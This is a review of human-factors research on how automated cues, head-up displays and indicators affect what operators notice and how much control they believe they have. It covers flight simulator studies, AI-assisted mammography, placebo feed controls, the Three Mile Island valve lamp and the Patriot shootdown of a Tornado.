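Detection systems outside the laboratory sometimes mark the wrong object. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, describes a 2001 experiment by Yeh and Wickens in which participants used cues to find targets during a simulated flight over terrain. When a cue pointed to the wrong object, they accepted that object as the target 40% of the time. This is automation bias, because they could have checked the object themselves.

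Warden reports that unreliable cues reduced tunnelling, possibly because people trusted them less and searched more widely. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) also found that tunnelling depended on how reliable the cues were. A more reliable detection system may therefore make operators less likely to notice the hazards it misses.

A cue can also be imprecise, indicating only roughly where the target is. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, varied the precision of cues on a helmet display and a hand-held one. When the helmet display showed little else, it was better for cued targets at every level of precision, because participants did not have to look back and forth, but it had no advantage for uncued targets. When it also showed irrelevant information, participants detected targets less well than with the hand-held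 display, and the clutter impaired detection more as the amount of data they had to inspect increased.

Imprecise cues are sometimes better. Warden cites experiments by Greenwood and Parasuraman in which small, exact cues worked best when cues were reliable, and larger ones worked best when cues were unreliable. A larger cue gives the operator an area to search, so she can still find the target if the system gets its position slightly wrong.

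The form of the cue also affects whether people check it. In the 2023 experiment by Warden and colleagues, 56 participants searched a room for a particular object among 48, either unaided or with one of three cues on a head-mounted display: an arrow pointing to the target, a small map with the target highlighted, or a picture of the target. For one group, the cue was wrong in 17% of trials. The arrow and map helped more than the picture overall, but participants were most likely to blindly follow the most effective cue when it was wrong.

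In the laboratory's earlier experiment, where every cue was correct, the arrow saved five seconds, the map four and the picture only one, but the picture improved accuracy about as much as the other two. This suggests that a picture helps by letting the operator compare the object in front of her with what she is looking for, whereas an arrow only shows her where to look.

### Can cues reduce tunnelling?

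Warden then compared single cues with pairs of cues in three experiments. Participants searched a still scene on a wide monitor in the first, searched a still scene through an augmented-reality headset in the second, and moved along a path in virtual reality in the third. In each experiment they looked for a routine target, which usually had a cue, and an occasional high-priority target, which never did.

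In the first experiment, 54 participants searched pictures of open ground for an object such as a rock, a log or a piece of plastic, among 12, 24 or 37 objects. The high-priority target was an improvised explosive device, which appeared in 17% of trials. Some cues, such as a central arrow, gave the object's general direction, while others, such as a highlight around it, gave its exact position, and a pair of cues could combine both kinds. The cues were always correct in one block and correct 83% of the time in the other, and participants knew from the instructions which block they were in.

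Cues improved search in all three experiments. Pairs of cues helped most with the headset. Its narrow field of view often left the target out of sight, so participants needed one cue to show them which way to turn and another to identify the object. Participants also followed wrong cues, slightly more often with a pair than with a single cue.

The evidence on tunnelling was weaker. Participants tended to miss the uncued high-priority target, but Warden describes this as a trend, so the experiments do not establish the effect. The first experiment was not well suited to detecting it because each participant saw only two explosive devices while searching without a cue, so the comparison with unaided search is based on about 108 trials. Unlike Yeh's participants, they were also instructed to find the routine target even when a device appeared, which may have made them less likely to miss the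 device.

Peillard, Cunin and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Improving Attention Redirection in Complex Systems*, used cues as a remedy for tunnelling. Their 18 participants stood at a 75-inch touchscreen showing ten moving simulated drones. Now and then a drone changed colour, and the participant had 15 seconds to touch it and line up a slider. Meanwhile, alerts appeared in the corners of the screen, and the participant had five seconds to press each one. Participants gained one point for each drone task and lost five for each missed alert.

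Participants wore an augmented-reality headset that showed a small map of the corners, a red line leading to the active alert, or nothing. Both cues significantly reduced missed alerts and mental workload. Participants responded slightly faster with the line than with the map.

This result is compatible with Yeh's because the cues served different purposes. Peillard and colleagues used them to draw attention from an absorbing task to something more important. In Yeh's experiment, they drew attention to a routine target while something more important, the nuclear device, lay nearby. Peillard's participants also expected the alerts and lost points for missing them, whereas the nuclear device was rare.

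The 2024 study therefore shows that cues can help busy people respond to events the system has detected. It could not show whether cues make people worse at responding to undetected events, because every important event had a cue. To test this, the experimenters would have needed an event that neither the map nor the line indicated.

### When do cues help overall?

Whether cues help overall depends largely on how many of the hazards the system marks. In an invented example, an operator finds 80% of hazards without cues. With cues, she finds 95% of the hazards that the system marks but only 60% of those it does not. If the system marks a share s of all hazards, the share she finds is:

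0.95s + 0.60(1 − s) = 0.60 + 0.35s

| Share of hazards marked | Found without cues, per 100 | Found with cues, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 91.5 |
| 75% | 80 | 86.3 |
| 57% | 80 | 80.0 |
| 40% | 80 | 74.0 |

The cues improve overall detection if the system marks more than about 57% of hazards and reduce it if the system marks fewer. The break-even share is L/(G + L), where G is the gain in detection for marked hazards and L is the loss for unmarked ones. Here it is 20/(15 + 20).

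In every row of the table, the operator deals correctly with 95% of the hazards that have a box, so she could not tell from the boxes which row she was in.

Counting hazards also leaves out how serious they are. When the system marks 75 out of 100, the cues help her find about 11 more of the marked hazards and make her miss five more of the others. If missing an unmarked hazard does more than 2.25 times as much damage as missing a marked one, the cues do more harm than good, even though she finds more hazards in total. This may well happen, because a system is likely to be best at detecting common hazards, and rare ones can do more damage.

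Operators may also miss a larger share of unmarked hazards as the system improves, if they search less when they trust it more. Suppose the system marks 90% of hazards and the operator finds only 40% of the rest. She would still find 89.5 out of 100, so the cues would help considerably, but she would miss most of the unmarked hazards, which only she can catch.

### Marks on medical images

Radiologists face the same trade-off with computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious spots on a scan. *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) studied this trade-off in 47 people with no medical training. The participants searched for targets hidden in visual noise while the experimenters tracked their eye movements. For some participants, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the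 distractors.

In the first experiment, marks showed where a target might be. They improved performance overall, but people missed unmarked targets more often than they missed equivalent targets without the system. In the second, marks were meant to help people identify an object rather than locate it, and they produced neither a benefit nor a significant loss for unmarked targets. People with marks looked at a smaller part of the image in both experiments, so narrower search did not always lead to more misses.

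These findings predate current AI systems, which are much better at detecting cancer. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography* (Gommers and colleagues, 2025) reports an eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists who read 150 breast scans, half of them showing cancer. With AI support, the radiologists were better at telling scans with cancer from normal ones, and the area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also looked at less of the breast and spent longer on areas with lesions.

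The narrower search was probably efficient on average, since accuracy rose. But average accuracy mostly reflects scans that the AI got right, so it is a poor measure of accuracy on cancers that the AI left unmarked.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each scan for risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas on high-risk scans. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, provide evidence on missed cancers because interval cancers include those that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

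There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it showed that AI-supported screening was no worse by the trial's own standard. Screening also detected a larger share of all cancers with AI support (80.5% against 73.8%), with no increase in false positives. These results are good evidence that the whole procedure's extra detections did not come with more missed cancers. They cannot isolate the effect of the marks, because the AI also determined how many radiologists read each scan. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to compare how often radiologists find the cancers that the AI leaves unmarked, with and without its marks on the screen.

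## Overlays, clutter and missed events

A box on a breast scan covers only a small part of the image, but a head-up display (HUD) puts symbols for height, speed, heading and the horizon across a pilot's view of the runway. It projects them onto a transparent screen in her line of sight. Its optics usually make them appear far away, so she does not have to refocus between them and the world outside. A helmet-mounted display does much the same but moves with her head.

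A head-up display (HUD) saves a pilot from looking back and forth between the instrument panel and the window. But it also puts symbols in front of things she needs to see, and it may hold her attention even when she is looking at the runway.

### What a shared line of sight saves

Wickens and Ververs (1998), in *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays*, compared head-up and head-down displays in simulated cruise flight. In their second experiment, 24 licensed pilots followed changing commands for heading, height and speed, and squeezed a trigger whenever they saw a helicopter hovering in the distance. The symbols appeared either over the outside view (the head-up display, or HUD) or on a monitor at the distance of an instrument panel, with similar contrast. With the HUD, pilots responded 0.66 seconds sooner to helicopters and 0.71 seconds sooner to new commands. They held their course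 equally well with both displays.

Their first experiment, with 20 pilots and a simpler simulator, shows that the HUD's benefit depends on legible symbols. The HUD symbols barely stood out from the sky and ground, while the panel symbols were bright on a black background. With the HUD, pilots flew less accurately and noticed new commands later, but they still spotted other aircraft sooner (in 2.9 seconds rather than 3.5).

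Fewer glances away from the window might also prevent accidents. In 1990, the Flight Safety Foundation reviewed civil jet accidents from 1959 to 1989 and concluded that head-up guidance could probably have prevented 31% of them. HUDs were only starting to enter civil aviation at the time, so the estimate can hardly account for accidents that a HUD might have caused.

The pilots in both experiments knew that aircraft would appear, and in the second they saw about 40 of them. The results are therefore good evidence about events that pilots are looking out for, but provide little evidence about events they don't expect.

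### Looking without noticing

A symbol can physically hide an object behind it. If a bright line crosses a distant aircraft, or the whole display is too bright for a faint aircraft to show through, paying more attention won't help much. *Display Compellingness*, a review by Wickens and Yeh (2018) for the US Federal Aviation Administration, attributes this problem to visual masking and treats it separately from attentional tunnelling.

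Tunnelling can cause inattentional blindness, which is the failure to see something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. A related failure, change blindness, is missing a change in a scene. *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task* (Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory experiment from 2007 in which participants searched for a green letter among other green letters and a single red one. The red letter would normally attract attention by itself, but it did so less often when participants had just been focusing on a small shape than when they had been focusing on a large one.

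Masking and tunnelling can occur together. Wickens and Ververs mention a military accident in which the pilot failed to see a barrier on the runway. The investigators thought that excessive brightness and too many symbols had probably fixed the pilot's attention on the display.

Researchers disagree about why people would attend to symbols separately from the scene they overlay. One possible explanation is that people attend to one distance at a time, and the symbols seem nearer than the runway. *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling* (Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir, 2005) discusses another explanation, that people group the symbols into a single object and attend to it separately from the scene behind it.

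Wickens and Ververs found little support for the distance explanation. In clear weather, their pilots used the real horizon to fly more accurately, so their attention was presumably on the distant scene. On that explanation, they should have spotted the helicopters sooner, but they didn't. Wickens and Ververs concluded that the pilots had divided their attention between the tasks of flying and watching for events, regardless of distance.

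Whichever explanation is right, the pilot has little chance of catching the lapse herself. With instruments on a panel, she knows when she last looked outside, but with a HUD her eyes are on the runway the whole time, so she has good reason to believe she is watching it. An eye tracker would support that belief, because it records the direction of her gaze and can't show whether she is looking at a symbol or the tarmac behind it.

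### An obstacle on the runway

The best-known experiment on this problem is reported in *Cognitive Issues in Head-Up Displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980). Eight airline pilots flew 18 approaches with a head-up display (HUD) and 13 with conventional instruments in a Boeing 727 simulator, in poor visibility, turbulence and wind shear. On one approach of each kind, an obstacle unexpectedly blocked the runway. Pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond to it with the HUD and 1.75 seconds without. Two of the eight never saw the obstacle when using the HUD.

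At 70 metres a second, a typical landing speed for an airliner, a plane travels nearly 170 metres in the extra 2.4 seconds. The same pilots followed the correct path more accurately with the HUD in every condition, both vertically and sideways, and this accuracy was the measure of their performance that they could monitor throughout the approach.

Two misses among eight pilots are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%, and the study included no statistical test of the difference. The HUD also showed different information from the conventional instruments, so its position may not have caused the delay. Wickens and Ververs cite a 1995 experiment by Wickens and Long that avoids this problem by using similar symbols on the HUD and the panel. Pilots using the HUD were slower to respond when a wide-body jet taxied onto their runway.

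Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, pooled all the studies they could find that compared the same information on a head-up display (HUD) and a head-down display. A later version covered 22 studies. The HUD was better for most tasks, except following a path in cruise flight and detecting events on final approach. On final approach, it was worse only when the event was entirely unexpected. According to Wickens and Yeh, pilots detected both changes in the displayed symbols and most outside events better with the HUD.

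A later analysis, *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), seems to contradict this. It pooled 25 simulator studies of unexpected events, such as a blocked runway, a radio tower near the flight path or a warning light. It separated the first unexpected event each pilot met from later ones, when the pilot already knew something might go wrong. Pilots missed 32% of the events overall.

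| Type of event | Missed with a HUD | Missed without a HUD |
|---|---|---|
| First unexpected event | 37% | 48% |
| Later unexpected events | 40% | 28% |
| Events outside the aircraft | 36% | 27% |
| Events on the cockpit instruments | 46% | 51% |

Pilots with a HUD missed significantly more outside events and more later events. They missed fewer first events, although the difference was not significant. Based on the older meta-analysis, one would expect a HUD to reduce detection most for first events.

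The likeliest reason is that the two groups of studies differed in more than the HUD. Several studies without a HUD had a compelling guidance display on the panel, which drew pilots' eyes away from the window, and no study with a HUD had one. Fadden and colleagues are therefore the better guide to what a HUD does, because their comparisons kept the information the same. Both analyses found that a HUD can make pilots more likely to miss unexpected events outside. (Christopher Wickens is an author of both, and of the FAA review, so their agreement is less independent than the number of publications suggests.)

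Wickens and Yeh conclude that the advantages of the HUD far outweigh its disadvantages, and recommend that airlines address the disadvantages through training. The evidence supports their conclusion for routine flying. But a meta-analysis of task performance gives a missed runway obstacle about the same weight as a late response to a heading command. Whether using a HUD is worthwhile also depends on how often runways are blocked and how often someone else, such as a second pilot or a controller, notices in time.

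### The SEEV model

Wickens and colleagues used a model called SEEV to predict which events pilots would miss. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, the four influences on where a person looks next. In its additive form, the pull of a place on the eyes is:

pull = sS − fF + xX + vV

S is salience, or how much the place stands out from its surroundings. F is the effort of moving the eyes or head there. X is expectancy, which is high where things change often. V is value, or a task's priority multiplied by the place's relevance to that task. The lowercase letters are weights.

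In an invented example, each influence runs from 0 to 1 and all the weights are 1. A pilot is looking at a constantly moving flight-path symbol that she needs for her main task. For the symbol, S = 0.6, F = 0, X = 0.9 and V = 0.9, so its pull is 2.4. The runway is vital but rarely changes, so S = 0.2, X = 0.1 and V = 1. If the symbol is on the panel, looking up takes effort (F = 0.5), and the runway's pull is 0.8. With a HUD, F falls to 0 and the runway's pull rises to 1.3.

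The HUD helps because the runway now draws more of the pilot's attention. But a rare event behind a compelling symbol is still easier to miss. The symbol draws her attention nearly twice as strongly as the runway does, mostly because she expects the symbol to change and does not expect the runway to.

To predict misses, Wickens and colleagues added an event to the model and measured how long the simulated eye took to reach it. The eye makes two fixations a second, and the model counts the event as missed if none of the 15 fixations in the first 7.5 seconds lands on it. If fixations were independent and one in 10 fell on the right area, the chance of missing the event would be 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. At one in 20 it would be 46%, and at one in 40 it would be 68%. A display that takes a modest share of glances away from the window can therefore cause many more misses.

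The model's six predictions correlated with the pooled miss rates at r = 0.73, and all fell within 14 percentage points of the observed values. This is modest support, because a correlation of that size across only six values would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Also, the only firm basis for the 7.5-second limit was that it fit the data, including these miss rates. Wickens and colleagues nevertheless used the model to compare planned cockpit procedures. It predicted that a pilot flying alone and monitoring a traffic display would miss 52% of very surprising outside events, or 83% if also dealing with an engine failure.

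SEEV explains missed events less well for a HUD than for a panel display. In the model, people miss an event when their eyes don't reach it, but some of Fischer's pilots missed the obstacle even though their eyes were on or near the runway. The six test conditions also did not include a comparison with and without a HUD. One can extend the model by treating the symbols and the scene as two sources in one place, as in the example above, but it then needs another assumption to explain why pilots did better when the symbols were on a panel. Perhaps having to look up from a panel makes pilots stop reading the symbols, and a HUD never forces that break.

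### Tunnels in the sky

A synthetic-vision display draws the terrain ahead of the aircraft from a database, so pilots can see it in cloud or darkness. It often includes a "highway in the sky", a tunnel of frames for the pilot to steer through along the planned route. Many of these displays are on the instrument panel.

The tunnels help pilots fly. In *Pathway concepts experiment for head-down synthetic vision displays*, Prinzel, Arthur and colleagues tested four kinds of tunnel with eight Boeing 757 captains, who flew 22 simulated approaches to Reno. The captains performed significantly better with the tunnels than with a display that had none. Wickens and Yeh cite other studies in which pilots with a tunnel also kept closer to the commanded speed.

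In 2009, Wickens and Alexander reviewed seven experiments on what pilots miss when they use these displays. The pilots flew a fairly realistic simulator with a wide view of the outside world. During otherwise routine flights, a hazard such as a blimp or an unmanned aircraft occasionally appeared outside but not on any navigation display. Wickens and Yeh report that pilots missed 52% of the hazards with synthetic vision and a tunnel, compared with 28% with conventional instruments. The 25-study analysis found a similar gap, with pilots missing 55% of very surprising outside events with a tunnel and 33% without one. Some of the same experiments probably contributed to both results.

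On a panel, much of this loss may come from pilots looking out of the window less. Fadden, Ververs and Wickens tested the tunnel on a HUD in 2001, where pilots could follow it with their eyes on the outside scene. Pilots flew better with the tunnel than with conventional landing symbols on a HUD, and they detected other aircraft 11% more accurately but 1.3 seconds later. They were also about four seconds slower to notice that the real runway was out of line with the guidance, a marginally significant difference. They tended to be better at noticing a blocked exit after landing, but there were too few of these events for a reliable comparison.

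The misaligned runway is the most worrying of these events. To notice it, the pilot has to compare the tunnel with the view outside and conclude that the tunnel is wrong, but she has little reason to make the comparison while she is flying neatly through the tunnel's frames. Her tracking error can be small even if the guidance doesn't lead to the runway, because it measures only how closely she follows the guidance.

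### Aiming with a helmet display

A helmet display can also require pilots to turn their heads to keep a symbol on a moving object. Van der Burg and colleagues studied this with 18 Dutch military pilots in a fighter simulator. The pilots flew in cloud and used a projected horizon line to keep the wings level while the computer kept rolling the aircraft from side to side. In most runs, they also had to move their heads to keep a drifting cross inside a circle. The circle was either 30 degrees wide, which made the task very easy, or 1.5 degrees wide, about the precision needed to aim a weapon. The remaining runs had no circle.

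After a minute, the aircraft began a steady roll to one side, slowly enough that a pilot in a real aircraft might not feel it. The table shows the furthest the aircraft rolled before the pilot corrected it, and how many pilots made the roll worse at least once during this phase by pushing the stick the wrong way.

| Aiming task | Largest roll angle | Pilots who steered the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
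| None | 11.4° | 6 of 18 |
| Large circle | 14.3° | 11 of 18 |
| Small circle | 17.9° | 14 of 18 |

Roll angle differed significantly only between the small circle and no circle. Pilots made wrong-way inputs more often with either circle than without one. This was true even with the large circle, where the task was easy and pilots kept the cross inside almost all the time.

Van der Burg and colleagues attribute the results to attentional tunnelling. That is plausible, but the pilots had been told to give both tasks equal priority, so they were supposed to take some attention away from flying. They may also have made the wrong-way inputs simply because they confused the two tasks' movements, as they moved their heads in the same direction as the cross but had to move the stick against the roll. The study compared aiming with not aiming, so it measured the effect of the aiming task. A helmet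 display used only for reading flight data might not have the same effect.

The pilots largely knew that their flying had got worse. In runs without added clutter, they rated their awareness of the aircraft's roll, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 97 without aiming, 80 with the large circle and 64 with the small one. Sixteen of the 18 said they had steered the wrong way at some point. Their sense of control therefore fell along with their actual control, probably because the horizon line stayed in view and tilted further after each wrong input. A pilot who overlooks an obstacle gets no such signal until much later.

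### How to measure clutter

In half the runs, Van der Burg and colleagues also added about 54 crosses to the display, the same colour as the target and similar in size. They expected these to make both tasks harder. The crosses had no significant effect on performance, but the pilots found them irritating. Measuring clutter by performance can therefore give a very different result from asking pilots about it.

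Counting the items on a display is the simplest measure of clutter. It is easy to apply to a design on paper, but a faint label counts as much as a flashing warning. In the second experiment by Wickens and Ververs, pilots detected helicopters more slowly when the HUD also showed items they did not need, such as wind and engine speed. When the extra items were dimmer, the delay was no longer significant, even though the number of items was the same.

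Rosenholtz and colleagues proposed a measure called feature congestion, in which software calculates how much colour, brightness contrast and line orientation vary within each small region of an image. Where they vary a lot, a new item would have to look very unusual to stand out, so the region counts as cluttered. Dimming the extra symbols should lower the score, which fits the pilots' faster detection. But a measure calculated from a still image leaves out movement, which probably explains why the extra crosses did so little harm. The target was easy to pick out because it followed its own path, while the crosses moved with the aircraft or the pilot's head. Van der Burg and colleagues also suggest that the clutter may have made pilots look straight at the target, which reduces interference from nearby objects.

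Neither measure reflects what the operator needs. A wind reading is clutter to a pilot searching for traffic but essential to one landing in a crosswind.

Operators can take that into account when they rate clutter, but their ratings reflect the task as well as the display. Van der Burg's pilots rated their irritation with the same crosses at 17 out of 100 when they had no aiming task, 37 with the large circle and 42 with the small one. A high rating may still be a useful warning that a display takes more effort to use, even if performance does not drop during two minutes in a simulator. In a study of landing displays that Van der Burg and colleagues cite, pilots also reported a higher workload with more cluttered displays.

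If clutter means that displayed items make other information harder to find or see, it should be judged by how well operators detect that information. A test has to include the events that the operator must not miss, since a display can hide traffic without affecting steering. Counts of displayed items and image scores are useful for choosing which designs to test.

### Aligning, dimming and removing symbols

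Designers can try to reduce tunnelling by aligning symbols with the scene. Such symbols, which engineers call conformal or scene-linked, lie over the real objects they stand for and move with them as the aircraft turns, so an outline of the runway stays on the runway. The aim is for the pilot to attend to the symbol and the object together.

Fadden and colleagues found an overall advantage for conformal symbols. Wickens and Yeh conclude that these symbols reduce but do not eliminate the loss in detecting unexpected outside events. The degree of alignment may not matter much in every task. In the first experiment by Wickens and Ververs, pilots did equally well with horizon and heading scales that matched the outside view exactly and with scales compressed to fit in more information.

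Alignment can only help with objects near a symbol or where the symbol leads the eye. A truck that has just driven onto the runway has no outline. The runway's outline also depends on the navigation system locating the runway correctly, and a convincing outline in the wrong place could be worse than no outline.

Another approach is to reduce the clutter by dimming or removing symbols. In the experiment by Wickens and Ververs, pilots took longest to respond to helicopters when all the symbols were bright, averaging 2.3 seconds. Dimming the inessential symbols brought response times close to those with only the essential ones shown. Wickens and Ververs say that dimming eliminated the delay entirely, although a study of 24 pilots could have missed a small remaining one. Pilots still noticed new commands on the instruments later when the extra symbols were dimmed than when they were absent.

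Removing symbols therefore helps more than dimming them when the pilot needs to read the instruments. But if she later needs a symbol that has been removed, she has to remember that it exists and call it up, perhaps when she is busiest. Automatic removal spares her that work but requires the system to recognise what she needs, and it is most likely to make an error in an unusual emergency.

Removing clutter also doesn't make a demanding task easier. Van der Burg's pilots flew worse when they had to aim, even on a display with little more than a horizon line, a cross and a circle. Protecting their flying would require making the aiming easier, giving one of the tasks to another person or to automation, or adding a warning that interrupts the aiming when the aircraft starts to roll.

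## Controls and indicators that reassure without giving control

An operator can read her display correctly and still be wrong about how much control she has. Sometimes a control has no effect. Sometimes an indicator shows the command sent to a machine, and the operator mistakes it for what the machine did. And sometimes a control works as labeled, but the operator has too little time or knowledge to use it well. Each of these can create an illusion of control, but they need different repairs, because a better indicator won't help someone who has one minute to decide.

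### Placebo controls

A placebo control is a button, slider or setting that appears to work but does not have its stated effect. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) gives fake crossing buttons and "close door" buttons in lifts as examples. Office thermostats are another popular example, but the claim that many are dummies rests mostly on press reports. A thermostat that can shift the temperature by only a degree is a weak control rather than a placebo.

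A description of a system can have a similar effect, even without a button. Hsu and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought they had performed better after hearing that an AI was adapting a task to them, although there was no such AI. In another study, people judged an "emotion meter" for their writing to be accurate when its readings were random.

Social media settings are convenient for studying placebo controls because users can rarely tell whether a setting worked. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, ran an interview study and an online study with an experimental feed. One of their controls was a "popularity" slider that randomised the posts. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. According to Hsu and colleagues, the placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale,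 compared with no slider.

Participants also tended to take responsibility when the feed did not match what they had asked for, whether the controls worked or were random. For an operator, this would matter more than the extra satisfaction, because if she blames herself when a control fails, she won't report the failure, and the engineers who could repair the control will assume that it works.

### Why did the slider please people?

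Hsu and colleagues tested the effect again with 762 adults from a random sample of the US population. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds, then rated their satisfaction with it and how much control they had felt. Some had a working slider with seven positions, each showing posts from a different band of popularity. Others had a placebo slider, which shuffled the posts and divided them into seven random batches. Both sliders started switched off, so people who ignored them saw the same chronological feed as people with no slider.

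The experiment compared four explanations for the original result:

| Explanation | Why a placebo slider might please people | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | They expect it to improve the feed and judge the feed accordingly | People who use it feel more in control and more satisfied |
| Clicking | They have learned to associate clicking with satisfaction | Clicking any button raises satisfaction but not felt control |
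| Sovereignty | They value being able to take control | Having a slider helps even if they never use it |
| Randomness | A shuffled feed is more varied and surprising | Shuffling helps even without a slider |

Hsu and colleagues tested the clicking explanation by giving some people a button that only swapped the first two threads in the feed. They tested randomness by giving others a shuffled feed with no control.

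Average satisfaction hardly differed between the five groups. The largest estimated difference, between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no slider, was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, with a 96% probability that the true figure was below 0.45. This comparison does not measure the placebo alone, but it shows that the placebo's average effect was far smaller than the original one-point effect.

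Any gain was limited to people who used a slider, and only 28% of those with the placebo used it. Using it raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12% and had a similarly small effect on satisfaction. The swap button and the shuffled feed made no practical difference.

Hsu and colleagues conclude that expectations are the most promising explanation. However, participants chose whether to use the slider, and those who expected more from it may have been more willing to try it and more likely to enjoy the feed. The analysis adjusted for several differences between participants, such as how far they generally believe they control events in their lives, but the researchers did not measure expectations because asking about them can change them.

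In follow-up tests, 123 people browsed their own Twitter feeds, and the average effect was again small. This time, people with a slider tended to report more control even if they never touched it, though they were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that "I felt in control" may have meant "I could have changed the feed" to people who left the slider alone and "I changed the feed" to those who used it. An operator's rating could be just as ambiguous, since an operator who has never pressed the emergency stop can only mean that she believes it would work.

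The original effect may have been larger because the feed in that study showed only ten posts at a time. Moving even a random slider brought up posts that people could not otherwise see, so the supposed placebo was useful. Hsu's participants could see more posts by scrolling down. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it shows how hard it is to build a control that only reassures.

Neither study provides much evidence about how long an operator would keep believing that a dead control works. People browsing for a minute have no particular goal and lose nothing if the slider fails. An operator who needs a control every day would probably discover the fault quickly, but she might never have the chance if the control is only for rare emergencies.

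### The valve lamp at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape.

The official inquiry, the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, regardless of the valve's position. The operators inferred that the valve had closed and did not heed other indications that it was open.

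The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, some 32,000 gallons of coolant (about 120,000 litres) escaped in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the system's capacity. The operators had a working backup valve and enough time to close it and stop the leak, but they did not understand that they needed to.

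In an invented example, a relief valve sticks open 2% of the time when it should close. A lamp shows "close signal sent" whether or not the valve closes, so an operator who sees it should still think there is a 2% chance that the valve is open. A sensor on the valve itself that is right 99% of the time would be more informative. If it indicated "open", the chance that the valve is open would rise to about 67%, and if it indicated "closed", the chance would fall to about 0.02%. An operator who takes the lamp as evidence that the valve has closed is mistaken, because it is good evidence only that the command was sent.

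The operators could have caught their mistake from several other readings. BTW Media lists a drain pipe hotter than normal, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure. Together these pointed to a leak, but some were less convincing at the time than they seem now.

The drain pipe was hot because coolant was passing through the open valve. The plant's procedures required staff to close the backup valve if the pipe's temperature exceeded 130°F (54°C). But the Kemeny Commission found that the temperature had already been well above that limit before the accident, and that staff had left the backup valve open. In the invented example, suppose the pipe is hot in 90% of cases when the valve has stuck open. If it is hot in only 5% of cases when the valve has closed, finding the pipe hot raises the probability that the valve is open from 2% to 27%. If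 a small leak keeps the pipe hot in 60% of cases when the valve has closed, the probability rises only to 3%. By tolerating the high temperature, the plant had made one of its best warnings much less useful.

The water level also misled the operators. They saw it rising and turned off the pumps injecting emergency cooling water, because they had learned to keep the level within limits. The reading was probably correct, but a high level in that part of the system did not mean that the reactor had enough water. The operators should have recognized from the falling pressure that it was losing coolant.

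They also had to find these readings in a control room full of warnings. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were always lit. Inspectors found many instruments out of calibration, and operators testified that a maintenance tag covered an indicator light for the emergency feedwater.

Other investigations had blamed operator error. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not think this explained the accident's fundamental causes. It also found that their training had not prepared them. The lamp was therefore not the only cause. A better-trained crew with fewer standing alarms might have distrusted it, and even this crew might have avoided the accident if the lamp had shown the valve's position.

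### The Patriot: a veto with a minute to use it

The US Army's Patriot system detects, identifies and shoots down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist, draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

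These two modes correspond roughly to levels five and six on a ten-level scale of automation that *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) takes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level five, the computer acts only if the operator approves. At level six, it acts unless she objects within a limited time. If she is confused or runs out of time, the computer does nothing at level five but launches the missile at level six.

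On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and its symbol showed it heading straight for the crew. The crew's equipment sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply.

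The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence says they launched the missile but does not say which mode the system was in. They could have held fire in either mode, and the inquiry concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing.

The crew had little reason to wait. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it did not focus on false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a nearby battery and lacked a wide picture of the airspace. Most of their evidence came from the same system whose classification they had to judge. The US investigation found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, and American Forces Press Service (2004)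 reported that the investigation found no negligence.

A veto does little good if the operator cannot tell correct engagements from mistaken ones. If she halts one engagement in ten at random, she saves, on average, 10% of the friendly aircraft and lets through 10% of the real missiles. She can stop any launch, but her vetoes do not make the system better at telling friend from enemy.

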